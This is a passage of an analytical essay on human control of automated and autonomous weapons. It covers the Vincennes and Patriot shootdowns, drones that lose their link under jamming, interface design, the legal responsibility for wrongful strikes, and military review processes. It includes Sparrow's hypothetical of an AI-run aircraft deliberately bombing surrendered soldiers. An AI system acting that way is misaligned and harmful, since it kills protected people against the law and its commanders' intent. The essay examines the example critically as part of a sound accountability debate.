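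Ashby's law is only an illustration here, because it counts possibilities in an abstract system and doesn't measure what soldiers can do. A supervisor may accept aborting in the last three situations, in which case two responses are enough. But that works only if aborting is harmless, and it often isn't for people defending themselves against missiles.

### The USS Vincennes

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising fast weapons. The captain of the Vincennes was, strictly speaking, in the loop, because he had to turn a key before the missiles could launch. The case still shows how much a crew can understand in a few minutes when the sensors are working.

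On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and once the aircraft was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had fouled, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply.

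The crew saw an unidentified aircraft flying straight at them from a base that had recently received F-14 fighters. It didn't answer repeated warnings. An operator had picked up a single transponder reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to that range while the airliner flew on. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that a sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

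When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, the air-defence officer asked to engage, but the captain held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. Then a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The ship's data tapes show that the aircraft climbed continuously. The air-defence officer could have seen this on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on to the captain without checking. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

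Medical specialists who advised the investigators thought "scenario fulfillment" could explain the false report. Someone already sure that a fighter is attacking may reject data that doesn't fit. The ship's Aegis combat system had measured the climb correctly, but it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

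The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the false report. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else the captain didn't know. Crist also sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face disciplinary action. American officers were judging an American crew, which is a reason to be cautious about their verdict on blame, but the data tapes make the account of the altitude error hard to dispute.

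Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, note that the frigate USS Sides had the same radar data as the Vincennes, but its captain didn't fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Sides was about 18 miles away and wasn't fighting gunboats, but it suggests that stress contributed more than missing data to the Vincennes crew's mistake.

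### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In 2003, the software of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, misclassified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in GMT). A Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

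The British inquiry found failures in almost everything operators need to veto an attack. The criteria for recognising a missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its operators couldn't see the wider air picture.

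The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Yet the inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could have held fire without identifying the aircraft if they had known it was safe to wait, but with an apparent missile coming at them they had no reason to think it was. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

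On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all reading classifications by the same software, their agreement was little extra evidence that the target was a missile.

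The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, explained why even a rare error was likely to kill someone. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million and the system misread one in a million, it would mistake three friendly aircraft for missiles. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

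### Whether air defence has lowered the standard of control

Bode and Watts studied the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and looked in detail at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that decades of using such systems have lowered the accepted standard of human control. As militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, and their remaining role is both minimal and impossibly complex. Bode and Watts argue that officials now treat this as normal, though no government announced it as a policy, and that it could undermine efforts to write meaningful human control into law.

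Bode and Watts say that an operator in control must understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to fail, and what is happening outside. The operator must also be able to question the machine's choice and abort. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of this. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences may fire. But Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, who thinks a "warm body" at the control station would satisfy this requirement.

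A case from Iran shows what can happen when the link fails. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't get through when he sought authorisation, and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The commander had an interest in blaming one operator and a bad connection, so his account needs some caution. Bode and Watts worry more generally that operators take the blame for failures in the design and organisation around them, a role other writers call a "moral crumple zone".

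One reply is that defenders would be hit without automation. Cummings says militaries let defensive systems fire by themselves because people often can't respond in time to incoming rockets. Singapore has raised a similar objection in the Geneva talks. The 2003 record also supports this view. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine Patriot engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. After the friendly-fire shootings, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an Air Force controller before firing. Hawley says this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly.

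The reply justifies automatic fire while missiles are arriving, but it doesn't justify the broad criteria, the missing radio equipment or the training that neglected false alarms, none of which saved time. Bode and Watts can't show how often supervisors stop a mistake, because they chose their four cases from systems that had failed. Their claim about a lowered standard is a plausible interpretation of practice, but they have weaker evidence for it than for their claim that these crews had little control.

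Such an accident happened as recently as 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

### How jamming removes the supervisor in Ukraine

Air-defence crews usually sit beside their weapons. A drone pilot in Ukraine may be ten kilometres away, and the radio link is most vulnerable just when a veto would matter most. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a jammer near the target has the same power as the pilot's transmitter, and the drone is ten kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jamming arrives

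(10,000 / 500)² = 400

times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is about 10,000 times as strong. Real radios have ways to resist jamming, but the advantage still shifts towards the jammer as the drone closes in.

Autonomous terminal guidance is a way round this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video.
2. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen.
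3. Software on the drone follows that vehicle from one video frame to the next.
4. If the link fails, the software steers the drone into the vehicle.

This drone isn't an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's test, because a person picked the target. But nobody is supervising it after the link fails. If a child runs up to the vehicle, or the software loses the vehicle behind a tree and starts tracking the one next to it, the pilot can't see this or call off the strike. If the software were changed to let the drone look for another vehicle of the same type after losing the first, the drone would also meet the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* makes a similar point about some loitering munitions, which are usually operated with human approval but seem able to strike without it.

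The technology has spread because it appears to work. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and they don't measure whether the chosen target was the right one. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which it said could track and hit moving targets from up to a kilometre away. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers that distance in about 33 seconds.

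Half a minute without supervision isn't much longer than the flight of an anti-aircraft shell in 1940. If the pilot had a clear view of the vehicle and its surroundings before marking it, the loss of control is modest. The loss becomes serious if the drone flies unsupervised for many minutes or can choose a new target, because the commander then depends entirely on a forecast made before launch.

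A designer could program the drone to abort whenever it loses its link. This would preserve the veto, but it would also let any enemy with a jammer stop the attack, so armies have a strong reason to program drones to continue. Boulanin and colleagues class fail-safe mechanisms among the limits on the weapon itself, and this case shows why, since whoever sets up the drone, not the pilot watching it, decides what it does when the link is lost. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre limits range and can snag or break, but it sometimes lets an army keep supervising its drones despite jamming.

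### What interface design can repair

Some of these failures have simple remedies. The large screens on the Vincennes couldn't show altitude in real time, so the captain and his advisers had to get it from smaller displays or from each other. Crowe recommended finding a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and putting the vital data where commanders wouldn't have to look back and forth. According to Bode and Watts, a seven-year research project later led to changes in the Aegis displays. An upward arrow next to Flight 655 might not have convinced a crew member already certain of an attack, but the captain would have seen it too.

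Puscas writes that an interface should provide observability, predictability and directability, meaning that an operator can see what the system is doing, understand how it will behave, and influence it. A better screen might have shown the Patriot crew which missile criteria the Tornado met, warned them that the battery had no codes for one transponder mode, and counted down the seconds until the last safe moment to fire. The countdown would have been the most useful, because a frightened crew could have seen from it whether they had time to wait for another radar reading. Similarly, a drone pilot's screen could show how old the picture is and warn that the link is about to fail while there is still time to abort.

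A simpler screen isn't always better. Puscas reports that many experts think a simple display only hides a system's complexity from the people who must deal with it. In Kuwait, the simple symbol for "missile" was part of the problem because it didn't show how broad the criteria behind it were.

Design can do less to keep operators attentive. Puscas describes a British proposal to keep them engaged by having them search for particular objects or explore anomalies, and other designers suggest messages that prompt them to check the system's status. These measures may help when little is happening, but they add work that the operator with 30 alerts an hour has no time for. An expert she interviewed thought operators need meaningful tasks throughout the process, instead of a role only at the end.

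Operators also need to feel free to use the stop button. Jensen and Sharp want states to encourage people to intervene, because they expect that people will increasingly defer to machines. They would not punish an intervention that was justified when the person made it, but they would hold someone responsible for an unjustified override that made things worse. If operators don't face the same scrutiny when they watch a mistake happen, leaving the weapon alone is safest for their careers.

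Many of the remedies the Ministry of Defence proposed after the loss of the Tornado did not involve the Patriot crew's screen. They included a transponder check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and closer coordination between those who plan airspace use and those who run operations. A working transponder would have prevented the misclassification, so the crew would not have had an engagement to veto.

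## Who can be held responsible when the system kills unlawfully

So many people contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003 that it is hard to decide who should be held responsible for it. Some philosophers go further and argue that once weapons are autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the weapons do.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual describes takes responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual says it will. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

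Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

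Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Put together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
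2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control or predict.
3. The programmers can't predict what the weapon will choose, and they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets.
4. The commander's orders influence the weapon's choices but don't determine them.
5. The machine can't answer for anything, because to punish it we would have to be able to make it suffer.
6. There are no other candidates.

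It follows that armies must not use such weapons. An army could declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to an officer who didn't control what happened.

Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do. The comparison suggests that states could make it an offence to deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, just as it is a crime to use child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight, without having to decide who was to blame for each shot they fired.

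Critics have attacked almost every step. According to Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reject the starting point, because they don't think the principle of individual accountability justifies giving up the weapons' benefits. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that machines can't be punished. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to hold the people involved responsible. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) and the military ethicist Lukas Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, deny that commanders must control a weapon's particular choice to be responsible for it. Crootof herself adds the state as another candidate for responsibility.

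Miller objects that people who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway are morally responsible for the result. The tracing condition described earlier similarly bases responsibility on a choice made before the harm.

The gap argument also covers fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally like long-range artillery, which sometimes misses. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine learn while in use, but Miller observes that an army can stop a weapon from learning during a mission, so its designers can test the same software the army will use.

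### A strike on the wrong lorry

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would only postpone the problem of assigning responsibility, because fast combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to remove that person. He adds that a pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe already depends on a judgement the pilot did not make.

The software has given the lorry from the earlier example a score of 0.87 and the label "probable launcher", but the lorry is carrying timber and four loggers. An analyst looks at the still image for 20 seconds and accepts the suggestion. A lawyer checks that there are no protected sites nearby, the commander approves the strike, and a drone operator fires, killing all four men. Nobody opened the full video, in which the driver stops to unload logs. The company that built the software had trained it on desert footage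 and mentioned this in the manual. Two other units had already reported logging trucks on their lists of launchers.

The strike probably broke the duty of precaution, because someone could have checked the video and there was no sign that the lorry was about to fire anything. Such a breach would make the strike unlawful, but not necessarily a crime. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that contributing to a death isn't enough for criminal responsibility, because prosecutors must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness.

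### The analyst and the drone operator

Crootof reads the law of war crimes as requiring wilful conduct, which includes recklessness but excludes ordinary negligence. The Red Cross's commentary, which she quotes, describes a reckless person as someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The wording of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, looks stricter. Unless another rule applies, it requires intent and knowledge, and someone who doesn't aim at a result must at least be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

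The analyst sincerely believed that the lorry was a launcher, and the label on the screen is good evidence of that belief. Automation bias helps to cause the deaths, but it also makes the analyst's mistake an honest one, which is harder to prosecute because someone who thinks they are attacking a launcher doesn't intend to attack civilians.

A prosecutor might do better by asking what the analyst knew about the software. In the earlier illustration, about a third of the lorries it flagged were ordinary. An analyst who knew this and still approved lorries without checking arguably accepted a one-in-three chance of killing civilians each time. That sounds like recklessness, but it may not satisfy the Rome Statute, since a one-in-three chance of deaths doesn't mean they "will occur". If the analyst didn't know the figure, the prosecutor could allege only carelessness, which the Red Cross's commentary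 treats as deserving at least disciplinary sanctions.

The drone operator has an even better defence. Miller argues that operators freely choose to fire and should not if it would be unlawful, but this operator saw only an approved target and had no reason to doubt it.

### The commander

Prosecutors can charge a commander directly for ordering a crime or for recklessly using a weapon that can't tell lawful from unlawful targets in the place where it is operating. Whoever approves strikes from the software's list may know little about any one lorry but a good deal about the list as a whole. If a third of flagged lorries are ordinary, and the commander approves ten strikes that nobody has checked independently, the chance that at least one hits an ordinary lorry is

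1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for them. I think he is wrong about commanders. A commander who keeps approving an unchecked list at these odds has foreseen the deaths well enough to answer for them, even without knowing who will die. I am less certain that a court would convict, since the commander still wanted to hit only launchers.

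Prosecutors can also turn to command responsibility, which makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime if the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, argues that this doctrine doesn't work if the subordinate is a fully autonomous weapon. A machine has no mental state, so it can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent. The commander may have no warning, may be unable to stop the weapon in time, and can't punish it afterwards.

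Much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from treating the weapon as a soldier. If it is a weapon like any other, the commander is its user and is directly responsible for using it recklessly. Human Rights Watch replies that the user will rarely have foreseen the casualties. But what users can foresee depends on what they know about the weapon, and they can learn a good deal from tests and earlier strikes.

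Command responsibility fits the lorry case better because the subordinates are people, but it still requires one of them to have committed a crime. Putting a person in the loop therefore closes less of the responsibility gap than it seems to. If the analyst approved the strike recklessly, the commander may be liable for tolerating that way of working, but if the analyst was merely careless, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

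The case would then depend on the two earlier reports about logging trucks. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that commanders have reason to know of a crime only if they receive information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same programming. It should do so more readily than one soldier's crime would for other soldiers, because copies of the same model have the same weaknesses.

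This standard also protects commanders who hear nothing, because they aren't liable for negligently failing to look for information unless something alarming has already reached them. Commanders are therefore safer from prosecution in an army that never collects reports of false alarms than in one with a good review loop, which creates evidence against them.

Some lawyers want to loosen the doctrine. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, suggested that states might need to amend it to cover autonomous weapons, and Geoffrey Corn proposed holding the officials who procure a weapon responsible for what it does. Crootof objects that such proposals would in effect create a crime of negligence. She thinks criminal punishment should be reserved for moral wrongs, and that extending it to accidents would damage the legitimacy of international criminal law.

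### The developer and the manufacturer

A programmer who deliberately made the software mark civilian lorries as launchers could face prosecution for a war crime. The engineers in this case didn't do that, and they told the army about the desert footage. Sparrow would say that responsibility then passed to those who used the software in a forest anyway. If the engineers had hidden test results showing that the software couldn't recognise logging trucks, they would look more culpable, but a prosecutor would still have to show that they were at least reckless about the deaths this might cause.

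Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame one another, which makes it hard to establish whose instructions led to an attack. Crootof is less worried, because courts regularly resolve such disputes.

Responsibility would be harder to divide, though, if the model kept learning after delivery. Suppose that when the company delivered the model, it would have scored this lorry at 0.72, below the army's threshold of 0.8. The army then let it learn from its analysts' decisions and counted every approval as proof that the target was a launcher. After a few months of hasty approvals, similar lorries score 0.87. The engineers can blame the analysts for teaching the model badly, and the analysts can reply that they trusted the score. Unless someone has kept the earlier versions of the model, nobody can establish how much each group contributed.

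In a civil case the loggers' families wouldn't have to prove intent, but they would face other obstacles under American law as Human Rights Watch described it in 2015. The US military is immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are immune if they followed the government's specifications and didn't deliberately mislead the military, and they have a separate immunity for claims arising from war. Even without these immunities, the families would have to show that the weapon was defective. This is difficult because the software is complex, there may be no comparable weapon, and a wrong strike doesn't by itself prove a defect.

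A company that hid its test results would lose the protection for following specifications, though perhaps not the protection against wartime claims. The law therefore gives suppliers some reason to be honest with the army, but much less to make sure it acts on what they disclose.

### The state and Crootof's proposal

Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold a state responsible for what its autonomous weapons do. A state answers for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, and Crootof argues that this applies whether we compare the weapon to a soldier or to a rifle. A state responsible for a violation owes full reparation, usually compensation when people have died. In the lorry case, the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the analyst, the commander or the software, because it answers for all of them. The families would need to show that the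 army could feasibly have checked the target, and the video shows that it could.

Getting a state into court is harder. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which can hear disputes only if both states consent. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. When Crootof wrote in 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

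Crootof proposes a new category, the "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation. A state that fielded an autonomous weapon would have to pay if the weapon did something that would count as a serious violation of the law of war, even if nobody had intended the harm or been careless. This is called strict liability, and many countries already apply it to dangerous but lawful activities. Crootof thinks it suits autonomous weapons because claimants would find it nearly impossible to prove whose carelessness caused a particular error.

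Strict liability also affects how often an army uses a weapon. Suppose an army checks every flagged lorry properly and still hits an ordinary lorry once in every 50 strikes. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing however many strikes it carries out, because it was careful. Under strict liability, it pays for one wrong strike if it carries out 50 and ten if it carries out 500, so it has a reason to avoid strikes it doesn't need.

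To make civil liability work, Crootof suggests a special tribunal and independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims when their own government won't. States have little obvious reason to agree. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force. Crootof replies that governments object to admitting guilt more than to paying, and that if they don't create civil liability before a disaster, public anger will lead courts to stretch the criminal law instead. She points out that the United States paid about $32 million to civilian victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But that sum is tiny compared with the cost of those wars, so compensation at this level may help families but would hardly discourage an army from launching strikes.

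Human Rights Watch also objects that compensation without fault carries no moral judgement and so doesn't give victims justice. This is true, but without such compensation many victims would get neither justice nor money.

A more practical weakness is that the proposal covers autonomous weapons, and in the lorry case a person approved the strike. An army could try to avoid strict liability by having someone click "accept" each time, so the proposal would give it a financial reason to employ people who approve strikes without checking them. Crootof discusses Flight 655 as an example even though the crew authorised the missiles, so she may not want human approval to rule out strict liability in every case.

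Her second article, *War Torts* (2022), starts from a broader gap in liability that existed long before autonomous weapons. Nobody is liable for unintended civilian harm if the attack was lawful. If there had been no video and the analyst had checked everything available, the strike might have been a lawful mistake, and the loggers' families would then have had no claim against anyone under international law.

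### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that investigators will blame someone too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to an account of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

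The same loop can lead investigators to blame one analyst or nobody, depending on what the rules require the analyst to do. Imagine two armies that use the same software, give their analysts 20 seconds per target, and make the same mistake with the same lorry. In the first army, analysts must verify every target, and the log records the analyst's name beside the word "verified". Investigators find that the analyst didn't open the video, so they dismiss the analyst without asking who decided that 20 seconds was enough. In the second army, analysts only have to confirm that a recommendation's score is above the threshold. The analyst, the lawyer, the commander and the engineers all followed their instructions, so investigators conclude that nobody was at fault.

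The two analysts had equally little control, and the armies differ only in what they wrote down as the analyst's duty. A moral crumple zone can also hide a responsibility gap, because the first army may see no need to find out who set the pace of work after it has dismissed its analyst.

Operators can still deserve blame. One test is whether a competent replacement with the same screen and time would probably have caught the mistake. By this test, an analyst who had ten minutes and a working video player but ignored the video is at fault. If the analyst had 20 seconds and 60 more targets in the queue, a replacement would probably have missed the mistake too, and investigators should turn to whoever designed the job.

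### Whether the gap comes from machines or institutions

Miller's main idea is that responsibility doesn't disappear when people share it. In one of his examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, a drone crew studies the video and confirms it, and the operator kills him on the commander's order. Each person is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the death. In the same way, the analyst, the operator and the commander share moral responsibility for the loggers' deaths, though not necessarily equal blame. Miller thinks designers and manufacturers can share it too if they knew the risks.

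Miller accepts that the law may not match this moral account, and he proposes redesigning people's roles to fix that. An army could give analysts a written duty to check independent evidence, along with the time to do it and the authority to refuse. An analyst who skipped the check would then clearly have failed in that duty. He would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

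A duty by itself would only create another crumple zone, so the person who holds it also needs the time and authority to carry it out. Miller recognises this and insists that the role and the technology must allow people to use their moral judgement. His account works less well for an engineer who finished work on the software two years before the strike and shares no particular aim with the people who carried it out. For that engineer, individual duties to test and disclose seem more useful than joint responsibility.

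Filler, writing for a US government institute, argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedural checks let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision, and blame passes down to the operators.

He models responsibility on the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her. By the same reasoning, commanders who can't explain when and why a targeting system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Developers are responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgement in context, and the state for the rules they all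 work under.

The lorry case mostly supports him. People chose the threshold, the 20 seconds and the move from desert to forest, and people failed to pass on the two reports. The captain's example also covers cases that criminal law doesn't, since an army can remove a commander for carelessness without proving recklessness. Removal is easier to justify than prison for someone who didn't foresee a particular death, which answers part of Sparrow's worry about unfairness.

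Filler and Sparrow reach different conclusions, but both object to using a weapon whose behaviour in a given setting nobody can reliably understand. Filler says a commander can't use it ethically or lawfully. Sparrow would keep it out of war because nobody could fairly answer for it. They disagree mainly about whether commanders can come to understand autonomous weapons well enough to answer for them, which will depend on the weapon and the battlefield.

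Filler's argument also implies that institutions can keep choosing to leave gaps in responsibility. After Flight 655, the Secretary of Defense withdrew the only letter of censure. A navy that removes captains for collisions can still decide that an air-defence mistake was nobody's fault, and an army investigating the loggers' deaths would be judging its own threshold, training and commander. The loggers' families would have to rely on that army to disclose that the video existed.

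## Recording, investigating and correcting what the system did

After the strike that killed the four loggers, the army can still keep the same mistake from killing other people. It first has to learn that the men were loggers, then find out why the software and the analyst mistook their lorry for a launcher, and make changes before the next strike. After an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly described accountability as making sure that failures in intelligence, verification or decision-making are "identified and fixed".

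The review loop can break at any of its steps, from keeping records to changing rules, software or staff.

### Where the review loop breaks

To reconstruct the lorry strike, an investigator needs the original video, the exact version of the model, the score and threshold, and a record of what the analyst saw and for how long. With these, engineers can run the software again and check whether it still gives 0.87. A log with only the analyst's name and the word "verified" isn't enough for this. A weapon that dives into its target destroys its own memory, so its last readings survive only if it transmitted them. Jamming that cuts its link to the supervisor also prevents it from sending those readings. Good records can show that people's sincere memories are wrong, as the data tapes from the Vincennes did.

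An army can correct a mistake only if somebody notices it. A drone's camera may show a burning lorry and four bodies, which the army wrongly records as a destroyed launcher. A feedback loop corrects only what its sensor measures, so an army that counts this strike as a success will learn to repeat it. If it investigates only when outsiders complain, it will also miss mistakes in places that no journalist or relative can reach.

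Random audits would help with this. By 11 March 2026, US forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of those strikes hit the wrong thing. The chance that a random sample of 150 strikes includes at least one of the mistakes is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even if an army couldn't thoroughly examine 5,500 strikes, it could examine a sample of 150 and use it to roughly estimate the error rate. This works only if the auditors can recognise a wrong strike, which may require talking to people on the ground.

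Secrecy is the main obstacle for a court or parliament trying to hold the army to account. The army holds the evidence and often has good reasons to keep some of it from the enemy, but classifying it also hides it from the court or parliament.

Even an accurate finding can come too late. If an army carries out s strikes a day, a share e of them repeat a mistake, and the correction takes T days, the expected number of repeats is

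s · e · T

If an army carries out 100 strikes a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong in the same way, it will repeat the mistake about once if it takes ten days to fix the fault, and about 12 times if it takes four months. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. Unless someone kept the old version, investigators can't reproduce the error or tell whether the update removed it or just caused it to occur with a different kind of vehicle.

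An essay from the Hoover Institution recommends investigating autonomous weapons failures in the same way as air crashes. Investigators first establish whether the user or the technology failed, then go back through the logs to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty component. The essay argues that this approach suits autonomous weapons because people have most control over them during the early political decisions and research, and least when they are in use.

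Civil aviation, however, separates preventing accidents from assigning blame, two jobs that the essay combines. Under international rules, safety investigators do only the first, partly because pilots who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. Armies have the same problem, because reports that help engineers fix the software are also evidence against commanders who ignored them. An army that wants both honest reports and discipline probably needs separate inquiries.

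### Nine places for oversight

Verdiesen and colleagues give the most systematic account of where oversight is needed. They distinguish a technical layer (the weapon itself), a socio-technical layer (the people working with it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise those people). Each layer needs oversight before, during and after the weapon is used, which makes nine blocks. To test the framework, they looked for an instrument in the Dutch armed forces that fits each block.

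| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervision in advance: a mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Oversight of the operation: the targeting process | Review: an evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Control in advance: rules of engagement | Ongoing control: a forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Account of events: an after-action report |
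| Technical | Input: the weapon control status, which sets how tightly people control the weapon | Feedback: guidance, in weapons that have it | Output: an assessment of the damage |

Before an operation, decisions pass down the table. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine how a unit may set its weapons. Afterwards, information should pass back up, from the damage assessment to the after-action report and then to the evaluation for parliament. A wrong entry in the damage assessment therefore misleads everyone higher up. For example, if it lists the loggers' lorry as a launcher, parliament will read that the strike succeeded.

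The Dutch system has some strengths. After each use of a weapon, a report goes through the military police to the public prosecutor, so somebody outside the armed forces sees it even if nobody has complained. The government also publishes its evaluation of each mission, including how often troops used their weapons. It sometimes orders a second evaluation five years later, but is not required to.

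Verdiesen and colleagues find that lessons from evaluations often don't reach the next mandate, perhaps because a national government writes the evaluation while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. The armed forces can more easily use their own reports to change their own rules of engagement. The paper recommends closing the feedback loop between evaluations and mandates as well.

Verdiesen and colleagues also divide the accountability gap into three kinds, which the lorry case can illustrate:

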